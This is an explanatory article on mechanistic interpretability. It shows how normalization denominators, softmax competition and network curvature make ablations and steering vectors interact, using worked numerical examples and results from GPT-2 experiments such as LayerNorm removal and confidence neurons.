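# How normalization, softmax and superposition make interventions on a neural network interact

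## Interventions and what it means for them to interact

A neural network computes its output from its input through intermediate numbers called activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to some of these activations while the network runs. To find out what part of a network does, researchers intervene on its activations and measure how the output changes. They use interventions to trace which parts of a language model produce a given behavior, and sometimes to alter the behavior without retraining the model.

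The joint effect of two interventions often differs from the sum of their separate effects, and this difference is called an interaction. Arithmetic inside the network can produce one. For example, two quantities that share a denominator will interact whatever they represent. So if one intervention weakens a model's honesty, another weakens its eagerness to please, and the two interact, the model may be trading off one tendency against the other, but the interaction could also come from the arithmetic alone.

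### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

The residual stream is the running sum at each token's position. It starts as the token's vector, and every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another by adding to it and reading from it.

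Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head divides a fixed total of attention among the current and earlier tokens using softmax, a function that turns scores into positive shares that sum to one. It then adds a mix of information from those tokens, weighted by their shares, to the current position's stream.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, called its neurons, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

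Normalization rescales the residual stream vector just before a layer reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, while LayerNorm subtracts the mean and then divides by the standard deviation. The layer's input therefore contains little information about the vector's original length.

At the end, the model normalizes once more and multiplies the result by a final matrix. This gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Experimenters often measure the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's.

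### Ablation and steering

Ablation replaces the output of a component, such as a head or an MLP layer, with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared zeroing components with inserting values from another input. The two effects differed by 0.224 to 0.852 across five test cases, and the paper treats them as two different operations rather than two estimates of one quantity. An interaction between ablations therefore means little unless the reader knows what replaced the components' outputs.

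Directional ablation removes only the part of an activation vector that lies along a chosen direction. Researchers usually find the direction by averaging the activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts, subtracting one average from the other and scaling the result to length one. If v̂ is that direction and h the activation vector, they replace h with h − (h·v̂)v̂. For example, if h = (5, 0) and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the overlap h·v̂ is 3, so the method subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no overlap with v̂. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) credits the technique to Arditi and colleagues (2024). Ablating a random direction is a useful control. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), doing so changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behavior under study persisted. Ablating the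 fitted direction removed most of that behavior.

Steering, by contrast, adds a vector v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which v is the average difference in activations between examples that show a behavior and matched examples that do not. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applied the method outside language models, to a small network that guides a mouse through mazes toward a piece of cheese. The difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese in the maze gave a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector during a run made the network much less likely to guide the mouse to the cheese.

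### The interaction contrast

Take two interventions, A and B, and run the network four times: with neither, with A, with B, and with both. For an output measure f, the interaction contrast is

f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

It is zero exactly when A has the same effect whether or not B is in place. The name comes from epidemiology. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives the same formula in terms of the disease risks of people with both, one or neither of two risk factors.

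Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, supply real numbers from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. One of their tasks uses sentences like "After Anna and Tom left, Tom handed the keys to", where the right continuation is "Anna". They ablated attention heads by inserting each head's output from a sentence with other names. For head 9 of layer 9 (L9H9) and head 1 of layer 10 (L10H1), the fall in the logit difference was:

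| | L10H1 intact | L10H1 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| L9H9 intact | 0 | 0.110 |
| L9H9 ablated | 0.294 | 0.412 |

The contrast is 0.412 − 0.294 − 0.110 + 0 = 0.008, about 2% of the joint effect, so for practical purposes the effects of these two ablations add.

Two MLP layers in the same model do not. Here the prompts read like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the measure is the mean logit of the year endings above 32 minus the mean logit of the rest. Ablating a layer replaced its output with its average output over prompts whose first year ended in 01.

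| | MLP2 intact | MLP2 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| MLP1 intact | 0 | 0.517 |
| MLP1 ablated | 0.374 | 1.107 |

The separate effects sum to 0.891, and the contrast is 0.216. (These tables record falls in the logit difference. If f were the logit difference itself, the contrast would be −0.216.) Vaidvanathan and colleagues infer that the two layers' functions overlap, so that each matters more once the other is gone. For MLP0 and MLP2 the contrast has the opposite sign, −0.391. This is consistent with a chain in which MLP2 depends on MLP0's output, so that ablating MLP2 does less further damage once MLP0 is ablated.

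A contrast describes one pair of interventions against a particular background. L9H9 hardly interacts with L10H1 but interacts heavily with the rest of the model. Removing its output from a run on the original sentence lowers the logit difference by 0.294, but inserting the same output into a run on the sentence with other names raises it by 2.575.

The size of the departure from additivity also depends on which components the experimenter picks. On the same names task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating eleven heads with related functions lowered the logit difference by 1.30, while the single effects summed to only 0.67. A random set of eleven heads was roughly additive. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured contrasts for 184 pairs of important neurons in one small language model and 43 pairs in another. The contrasts were noisy and did not add up to a consistent correction,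 so summing single effects remained a fair first approximation.

Whether two interventions interact also depends on the scale of f. This problem is familiar in medicine, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes it for trials of two treatments. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 10% with neither intervention, 20% with either one, and 40% with both. If effects are measured as differences, the contrast is 10 percentage points. If they are measured as ratios, there is no interaction, since each intervention doubles the probability and both together quadruple it. A researcher who measures probabilities and another who measures logits can disagree about whether the same two interventions interact without either being wrong.

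### Small pushes and second derivatives

For small interventions, calculus gives the size of the contrast. Let an experimenter push the activation vector h a small distance s along a direction u and a small distance t along a direction v. To second order,

f(h + su + tv) ≈ f(h) + s(∇f·u) + t(∇f·v) + ½s²(uᵀHu) + st(uᵀHv) + ½t²(vᵀHv)

Here ∇f is the gradient, the list of slopes of f in each coordinate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives: its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in coordinate i changes as coordinate j moves. Setting t to zero gives the run with u alone, and setting s to zero gives the run with v alone. Now form the contrast. The constant f(h) enters twice with a plus and twice with a minus, so it cancels. Every term that contains only s, or only t, appears once in the joint run and once in a single run, so it cancels too. What remains is

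interaction contrast ≈ s·t·uᵀHv

The interaction is the product of the two push sizes and the rate at which the slope along u changes as the activations move along v. Halving both pushes therefore roughly halves each separate effect but cuts the interaction to a quarter. As a result, weak interventions will look additive in almost any smooth network, and their additivity is poor evidence that they act on unrelated mechanisms.

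A function can curve without making interventions interact. In x² + y², the effects of pushing x and pushing y add exactly, because no term contains both variables. In x·y, they don't. Starting from x = 2 and y = 3, pushing x by 0.1 raises the function by 0.3, and pushing y by 0.2 raises it by 0.4. Doing both raises it by 0.72, so the interaction is 0.02, the product of the two pushes.

Real interventions are often large, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove an exact version for them. If the two changes to the stream are δ₁ and δ₂, the contrast equals δ₁ᵀH̄δ₂, where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. If the rest of the network is affine (a constant plus a linear function) over that parallelogram, the contrast is zero however large the changes are. They derive this for one component and everything that bypasses it, but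 the algebra holds for any two vectors added at the same point. For pushes in different layers, the mixed second derivative of f in s and t replaces uᵀHv.

When a unit has a sharp kink, the Hessian at the starting point can miss the interaction entirely. For example, if a unit computes max(0, x + y − 1), its Hessian is zero at x = y = 0. Raising either input alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both makes it 1, so the contrast is 1. *SmoothHess* (2023) addresses this by convolving the network with a Gaussian before taking second derivatives.

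Nobody computes all of H for a large model, since it has almost 17 million entries when activations have 4,096 dimensions. Azizi and colleagues estimated only its sharpest and flattest directions, using a loss that measures how well a steering vector induces the target behavior. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the curvature was 50 to 3,727 times greater along the sharpest direction than along the flattest. Two pushes of fixed length may therefore interact strongly or hardly at all, depending on their directions.

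### Why an additive stream does not respond linearly

The residual stream is a sum, and Elhage and colleagues write of its "deeply linear structure". In a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt argues that this does not mean a vector added early on will carry through to the end and shift the output in proportion.

Hewitt starts by writing the residual stream at some late layer as the sum of all earlier attention and MLP outputs, each with weight one. Adding a vector v after layer q leaves the outputs of layers up to q unchanged, but every later layer reads a changed stream and so computes a changed output. The new stream is therefore not the old sum plus v, or even the old sum plus some simple function of v. Hewitt attributes this mostly to the MLP nonlinearity and to normalization, and partly to attention, which also draws on other positions.

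A toy case with a single number shows this. Suppose the stream holds h = 1 and one later layer adds h² to it, so the final value is 1 + 1 = 2. Adding 1 to the stream before that layer gives 2 + 4 = 6, which raises the result by 4. Making two such additions together gives 3 + 9 = 12. The stream is exactly the sum of what went into it in all four runs (neither addition, each alone, and both), but the contrast is 12 − 6 − 6 + 2 = 2 rather than 0.

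Hewitt also argues that this kind of additivity is not specific to residual networks. In a network without residual connections, each layer's activations are also a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weight one on the latest and zero on the others. If additivity made a transformer linear, it would therefore make every neural network linear. The exception is the end of the model, where the logits are a linear function of the normalized final vector.

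The disagreement with Elhage and colleagues is narrow, because they mainly analyze models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they set layer normalization aside for simplicity. Such a model is linear if the attention shares are also fixed. But in full-size models, layers can work against each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that in five of seven major open-source model families, adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the stream. If a vector is added at one layer, the next layer may well partly cancel it.

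### Two steering vectors at once

Additive interventions still often work. Hewitt accepts this as an empirical finding and denies only that the architecture guarantees it. They worked in the maze network, for example, which has no persistent residual stream. Mini and colleagues made a second vector that draws the mouse toward the top-right corner, the region where the cheese always lay during training. When they added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector in the same run, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the corner, although they had expected the two vectors to interfere. Alex Turner, a member of the team, wrote in a 2023 post that the vectors have "roughly additive effects", but the evidence is pictures of the network's preferred moves, not a measured contrast. The response to each vector was also not linear. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more,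 and subtracting the corner vector did not keep it from the corner.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) notes that some studies of combined steering vectors in language models report destructive interference and others mild success, and that none isolates the cause. In its own experiments, combinations were reliable when the vectors were nearly perpendicular and less reliable as their directions became more similar. The term uᵀHv would follow this pattern if curvature were equal in all directions, but where curvature is uneven, perpendicular vectors can also interact. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) assume that interventions interact and train gates that adjust each vector's strength to the current activations and the other interventions.

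These results don't establish what the vectors act on. The maze result could mean that the network has two drives, one toward cheese and one toward the corner. A commenter under Turner's post proposed instead that the network has a single objective, something like x + y + 10 for finding the cheese, and that the corner vector only makes it register an open path to the corner. Additive effects fit both accounts. Non-additive effects do too, but they could also arise just because the network passes a sum through a nonlinear function, so they don't establish that some process weighs two drives against each other.

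## Normalization: one denominator shared by every component

Normalization divides the residual stream by a number computed from the whole vector, so whatever one component adds to the stream changes the scale of every other component's contribution to the next layer's input. Two interventions can therefore interact even if all they share is the stream they act on.

### What the formulas contain

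Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that practically all large language models use one of two versions. For a vector x with d entries they are

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, where σ = √((1/d) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² + ε)

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r, where r = √((1/d) Σxᵢ² + ε)

Here μ is the mean of the entries, γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If x = (1, 2, 6) and we ignore γ, β and ε, the mean is 3 and σ is 2.16, so LayerNorm gives (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). RMSNorm divides the original vector by r = 3.70 and gives (0.27, 0.54, 1.62).

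Most of this is linear. The layer that reads the normalized vector begins by multiplying it by a matrix W and adding a constant b. Scaling the entries by γ and then multiplying by W is the same as multiplying by a single matrix, W·diag(γ). Subtracting the mean is also a matrix multiplication, by I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is a vector of ones. And β just adds Wβ to the constant. Researchers can therefore compute

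W′ = W·diag(γ)·(I − (1/d)11ᵀ) and b′ = b + Wβ

once, store them in place of W and b, and write the layer's first step as W′x/σ + b′. This is called folding. It leaves only the division, which no fixed matrix can reproduce because σ changes with x. (Batch normalization, an older method, leaves no such remainder, because once training is over it divides by fixed numbers.) After folding, the difference between the two versions hardly matters: σ is simply the root mean square of the vector after centering.

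The input x is a sum of component outputs c₁ + c₂ + …, so c₁ contributes w·c₁/σ to what the layer reads along a direction w. The numerators add across components, but σ depends on all the components together and is not a sum of one term from each.

### Two perpendicular pushes that interact

A vector with three entries is enough to show the effect. Let the readout be f(x) = x₁/‖x‖, the first entry divided by the vector's length, which is RMSNorm without the constants. Start at (3, 0, 0) and add 4 to the second entry, the third, or both:

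| | Third entry 0 | Third entry 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Second entry 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second entry 4 | 0.6 | 0.469 |

The lengths in the four runs are 3, 5, 5 and 6.40. Each push alone lowers the readout by 0.4, from 1 to 0.6. The joint run gives 0.469, whereas it would give 0.2 if the effects added, so the interaction contrast is 0.469 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 1 = +0.27. The two pushes are perpendicular to each other and to the readout direction, so neither changes the first entry. They interact only because both lengthen the vector, and the second push lengthens it by less when the first is already in place.

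The same four numbers describe an ablation experiment if one starts at (3, 4, 4) and removes entries. Removing either one alone raises the readout by 0.13, but removing both raises it by 0.53, twice the sum. A researcher who saw this in a real network might conclude that the two components back each other up. Here they share no function at all. (The denominator likewise accounts for part of self-repair, in which later parts of a network offset an ablation.)

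As in the earlier examples, the interaction depends on the scale of measurement. For 1/f² the four values are 1, 2.78, 2.78 and 4.56, and the contrast is exactly zero because the squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add. But nobody measures a model's behavior by the inverse square of a logit, and the interaction remains on the usual scales.

### Where the second derivative misses it

For small pushes, the contrast is roughly the product of the push sizes and the mixed second derivative. Here that derivative is

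∂²f/∂x₂∂x₃ = 3x₁x₂x₃/‖x‖⁵

At (3, 0, 0) it is zero, since x₂ and x₃ are both zero. Anyone who computed the Hessian only at the starting point would conclude that the pushes add. To find the interaction one has to expand f further. With pushes of size s and t,

f(3, s, t) = 3/√(9 + s² + t²) = 1 − (s² + t²)/18 + (s² + t²)²/216 − …

The first term that mixes s and t, s²t²/108, is fourth order. Shrinking both pushes from 4 to 0.4 reduces each separate effect from 0.4 to 0.0088, a factor of about 46, but reduces the interaction from 0.27 to 0.00023, a factor of more than a thousand. The expansion is also useless for the original pushes, because at s = t = 4 its leading mixed term is 2.4, about nine times the true interaction.

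The zero is special to this starting point. For a general readout w·x/‖x‖ and pushes along directions u and v, the mixed derivative is

uᵀHv = −[(w·u)(v·x) + (w·v)(u·x) + (w·x)(u·v)]/‖x‖³ + 3(w·x)(u·x)(v·x)/‖x‖⁵

Every term contains an overlap between the two pushes, or between a push and the current vector. In the example all of these overlaps are zero. The derivative stops being zero in several ordinary situations:

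- The vector already has a part along both pushes. At (3, 1, 1) the derivative for the second and third entries is 0.022.
- The pushes overlap with each other. Two pushes 60 degrees apart, both perpendicular to the first entry, give −0.056 at (3, 0, 0).
- One push acts on the readout itself and the other on something the vector already contains. At (3, 1, 0) the derivative for the first and second entries is 0.054.

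Ablations usually fall under the first or third case, because they remove something that is in the stream. A steering vector may come closer to the special case if it points in a direction that the stream hardly uses. Its effect on the denominator then depends on its length relative to the stream. Adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the stream increases the stream's length by only half a percent, but adding one of equal length increases it by 41%.

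A push along the stream's own direction can leave the readout unchanged and still weaken the effect of another push. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that with a final normalization (and ε set to zero), the gradient of any loss has no component along the last hidden vector, because rescaling that vector doesn't change the output. In the example, going from (3, 0, 0) to (6, 0, 0) leaves the readout at 1. But adding 4 to the second entry now lowers the readout only to 0.83 instead of 0.6, so the first push removes more than half the effect of the second.

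Dividing a vector by its length can serve the same function as an ordinary nonlinear unit. Heimersheim cites experiments on toy models in which LayerNorm was the only nonlinearity. If a two-entry vector has first entry x and second entry 1, its normalized first entry is x/√(x² + 1), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. If we instead take points on a circle of radius 1, add 2 to the first entry and then normalize, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both end up with a first entry of 1, while (0, 1) ends up with 0.89. This separates the two extremes from the middle, much as an absolute value does. One way to investigate whether large models use normalization like this is to remove the division.

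### Removing the division from GPT-2

Heimersheim removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small by replacing σ with a constant, its average over many tokens, so that everything left could be folded into the weights. The average is a reasonable substitute because σ varies little from token to token, except at the first position and at the markers between texts, where it is much larger. Replacing σ everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair, but replacing it one layer at a time, with further training (fine-tuning) in between, worked. After about 500 million tokens and two hours on one graphics processor, the model scored 29.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. A control that kept LayerNorm and was fine-tuned the same way scored 30.0%.

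In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They removed the division first at the inputs to the MLP layers, one layer after another, then at the inputs attention uses to compute its scores, then at the inputs that carry the information attention moves, and last before the final matrix. In GPT-2 Small, the removals ran from step 20 to step 104 of a 300-step run, with about half a million tokens per step. They also added a term to the training loss that penalized differences in σ between token positions. An early version without this term worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on the larger models.

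Their measure of cost is cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. They evaluated it on a filtered sample of The Pile, a large collection of text:

| GPT-2 size | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | Cost against fine-tuned control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
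| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

The loss increase is small at every model size and smaller in the two larger models, but longer fine-tuning left it about the same. Heimersheim estimated that an increase of 0.05 in GPT-2 Small is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, although its median loss was close to the original model's. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused the high average. They contained characters or combinations that were missing from the fine-tuning data, and after these characters the loss on single tokens reached the millions. The formula suggests that this is possible because dividing by the vector's length limits every logit, while dividing by a constant lets an unusually long vector produce unusually large logits.

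Fine-tuning changed the rest of the network to suit the constant, so these models differ from GPT-2 by more than the deleted operation. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the first token's vector grows from a length of about 500 to about 3,600 in an early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500, as it does for other tokens, even in runs without the extra loss term. The experiment therefore shows that a GPT-2 can work without the division, but not how much the original GPT-2 uses it. Heimersheim's attempt to replace every σ at once, without retraining first, failed, which indicates that the original depends heavily on the division.

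### Attribution with and without the denominator

Removing LayerNorm also lets researchers measure how much the denominator distorts the results of their tools. Direct logit attribution estimates a component's contribution to a logit by dividing its output by the denominator from the unmodified run and multiplying by the final matrix. The true direct effect is the original logit minus the logit obtained after subtracting the component's output from the final stream and recomputing the denominator. In the three-entry example, the vector (3, 4, 0) contains a component (0, 4, 0). Attribution gives this component a contribution of zero because its first entry is zero. Its true effect is −0.4, which comes entirely from the change in the denominator.

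Baroni and colleagues compared the two measures for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. It was 58% in the fine-tuned control that kept LayerNorm and 0% in the model without LayerNorm, where the two measures are equal by algebra because there is no division. The 49% error in GPT-2 Small means that holding the denominator fixed, a common approximation, can produce errors about half as large as the effects it is meant to estimate, even for one component at a time.

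Removing LayerNorm did not improve a second tool, attribution patching. Activation patching inserts an activation from one prompt into a run on another and records the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change from the gradient alone, which takes much less computation but treats the network as if it were linear. Many researchers blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors. Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 prompts from the names task described earlier, patching the residual stream before each layer. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They conclude that other nonlinearities probably cause the errors.

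Attribution patching fails because of curvature, which also makes interventions interact. If removing every normalization leaves the error unchanged, then attention and the MLP layers must contribute a good deal of curvature. But the test used one small model and one task. It also measured curvature along one patch at a time, so it doesn't show how much the denominator contributes to any particular interaction.

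### Neurons that act through the denominator

An interaction that comes from the denominator is mechanical, meaning that it arises from general-purpose arithmetic regardless of what the interventions represent. Confidence neurons, also called entropy neurons, are evidence that the network still makes use of it.

These neurons sit in the last MLP layer. Their large output weights suggest that they matter, but their outputs barely move any logit relative to the others. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained this in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. The final matrix of GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in its input have almost no effect on those logits. Confidence neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. Their output lengthens the stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink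 together. The push on the second entry does the same in the worked example. If there are only two options and their logits differ by 2, softmax gives them 88% and 12%. Multiplying both logits by 0.6 changes the split to 77% and 23%, which makes the model less confident but keeps the options in the same order.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once letting the denominator change and once holding it at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six confidence neurons, holding the denominator fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

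The clearest use they found is in repeated text. They gave GPT-2 Small a sequence of 100 tokens twice, so that it could easily predict the second pass by copying the first. One confidence neuron became more active on the second pass. When they capped it at its average level from the first pass, the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text the same neuron slightly worsens correct predictions and reduces the penalty for confident wrong ones, so they describe it as a hedge. Its activity depends on attention heads that detect repetition. Disabling one of these heads lowered the neuron's activity substantially. Disabling either of two others alone made little difference, but disabling them along with the first lowered it further. This interaction between heads arises before the final denominator is applied.

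Models without LayerNorm provide a second test. Baroni and colleagues found the same confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with and without LayerNorm, with the same large weights in the same kind of direction. In the original model, ablating the top three together lowered the entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither. That model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 against 2.86 in the original. The loss of these neurons' effect explains only part of the difference between models with and without LayerNorm. Ablating the top three in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that kept LayerNorm lowered its entropy to that of the version without LayerNorm, but a gap of about 0.06 in the loss remained.

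So a network can learn to use the denominator, and an interaction that passes through it may be part of that use. Suppose a confidence neuron has scaled all logits by 0.6. Intervention A raises the difference between two unscaled logits from 2 to 3, and intervention B silences the neuron. The scaled difference is 1.2 with neither intervention, 1.8 with A, 2 with B and 3 with both, which gives a contrast of 3 − 1.8 − 2 + 1.2 = 0.4. The arithmetic would be the same for two arbitrary interventions, but here B switches off a mechanism that regulates confidence. Tracing an interaction to the denominator therefore shows how the interaction arises, but not whether the network makes use of that route.

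In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether confidence neurons play a role when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. A typical prompt states that Kentucky's official language is Japanese and then asks for the language. They replaced the activations of 12 confidence neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model, with their averages. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to the prompt's version, compared with 0.3% when they used random neurons instead. Of the answers that had come from the model's own knowledge, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither source switched to the prompt's version.

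The final denominator is unlikely to have caused the switched answers, which they interpret as confidence neurons holding back copying. The models always gave their highest-scoring token, and dividing every logit by the same number can't change which is highest. This holds exactly in a Llama model, which uses RMSNorm and adds no constant afterwards. So the switched answers must come from the small amount these neurons add directly to the logits. The final denominator can still affect how often a model picks each option when it samples at random. Normalization inside the network can also change which option scores highest, because later layers respond nonlinearly to their inputs.

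### Which results carry over to current models

The algebra applies to any model that divides by σ or r. The worked example uses RMSNorm, as the Llama models do, so perpendicular interventions will interact in those models for the same reason as in GPT-2. The experimental findings are less certain to transfer to other models.

Large models can work without the division if another function replaces it from the start of training. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters with an S-shaped function (tanh) applied to each entry separately, and the loss was about the same as with RMSNorm. This removes the shared denominator, but tanh is also nonlinear. The result does not show whether the division could be removed from a large model after training, leaving only a linear map, as it was in GPT-2.

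Baroni and colleagues have narrowed their claims about LayerNorm. The first version of their paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that LayerNorm is not essential "in these models". In their conference slides, Baroni, Khara and colleagues list as open questions whether removing LayerNorm works beyond GPT-2 XL and why the resulting models are overconfident. They had begun work on Pythia, another family of models, but ran out of time. Training also became less stable as the models grew, so the small drop in performance in GPT-2 Large and XL is only weak evidence that the same procedure would work on models hundreds of times larger.

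Kanavalau and colleagues offer some independent support. While training small models from scratch on simple stories, they gradually removed the division from every normalization except the final one, and the loss rose by 0.7% to 1.5%. When they removed the final normalization too, the logits grew rapidly, because once the right answer has the largest logit, scaling up all the logits always reduces the loss. Adding a term to the loss to hold the scale steady prevented this. Their largest model trained from scratch had 30 million parameters, and they leave open how well the method works with the extreme activations found in large models.

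Stolfo and colleagues found confidence neurons that act through the denominator in models other than GPT-2, including Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, but their strength and direction vary. A post by Baroni's team, also called *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports that the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL have about a tenth of the effect of those in GPT-2 Small and act in the opposite direction, making the model more confident.

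*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The confidence neurons were largely the same, so the paper concludes that they can't explain the change in the model's confidence. But it identified the neurons from their weights alone, and similar weights don't guarantee a similar effect. In GPT-2 without LayerNorm, neurons with the same weight pattern have no effect. Post-training could change how strongly these neurons fire or the norm of the rest of the residual stream, and either would change how much they shrink the logits.

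## Softmax: competition for a fixed total

Like normalization, softmax divides by a number that depends on every input, but its outputs must also sum to one, so when one output rises, the total of the others falls by the same amount. Transformers use softmax in the attention heads and on the final logits, and both uses make interventions interact. Researchers can remove the interactions caused by the final softmax by measuring the output on a different scale, but this does not remove the ones caused by attention.

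### The formula and its derivatives

For scores z₁ to zₙ, the share of option i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding a constant to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The first derivatives are

∂pᵢ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and ∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = −pᵢpⱼ for any other option j

Raising an option's own score increases its share, and raising a rival's score reduces it. Both slopes depend on the current shares, so an intervention that changes the shares also changes the effect of the next intervention. For three distinct options, the product rule gives

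∂²pᵢ/∂zⱼ∂zₖ = −(∂pᵢ/∂zₖ)pⱼ − pᵢ(∂pⱼ/∂zₖ) = 2pᵢpⱼpₖ

This mixed derivative is largest when each of the three options holds a third of the total, where it equals 2/27, or 0.074.

The interaction is close to zero when the softmax is saturated (one option holds nearly all the weight), because at least two of the three factors are then tiny. With shares of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, it is 0.00005, about 1,500 times smaller than with equal shares. The slope between the leader and a rival, −pᵢpⱼ, has only one tiny factor and shrinks by a factor of about 22. So for small pushes, saturation reduces the interaction far more than the separate effects.

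### Two tokens that compete with a third

An attention head scores each token with the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the token's position. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which the head uses to mix the tokens' value vectors. The value vectors carry the information the head moves.

Suppose a head gives three tokens equal scores. One intervention raises the second token's score by 2, and another raises the third token's score by 2. The weight on the first token is then:

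| | Third score unchanged | Third score +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Second score unchanged | 0.333 | 0.107 |
| Second score +2 | 0.107 | 0.063 |

The interaction contrast is 0.063 − 0.107 − 0.107 + 0.333 = +0.18. Raising only the third score lowers the first token's weight by 0.227, but raising it after the second score has been raised lowers that weight by only 0.043, because the weight is already small. Neither intervention changes the first token's score or its content.

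The mixed derivative predicts an interaction of 2 × 2 × 0.074 = 0.30, which is too large because the derivative shrinks as the first token loses weight. For pushes of 0.2, it predicts 0.0030, close to the true value of 0.0029.

Attention scores are another source of interaction, since each score is the product of a query and a key. If the query is 12 and the key is 15, the score is 180, and setting either to zero reduces it to 0. Setting both to zero has the same effect, so the contrast is 0 − 0 − 0 + 180 = 180 before softmax is applied.

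### Probability and log-odds

Suppose a model assigns equal output logits to two options, and interventions A and B each add 2 to the log-odds of the first. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which with two options is the difference between their logits.

| Scale | Neither | A | B | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
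| Log-probability | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.127 | −0.018 | −0.457 |

The interventions add exactly in log-odds, but the second seems to have little effect on the probability because the first has already raised it close to 1. Many researchers use log-probability instead, but it has the same problem because it levels off at zero.

The sign of the interaction in probability depends on the starting log-odds. If they start at −4, the four probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, and the contrast is +0.28. If they start at −2, the contrast is zero. The same two interventions can therefore seem to reinforce each other on one prompt, add on another and weaken each other on a third, even though they change the logits by the same amount each time.

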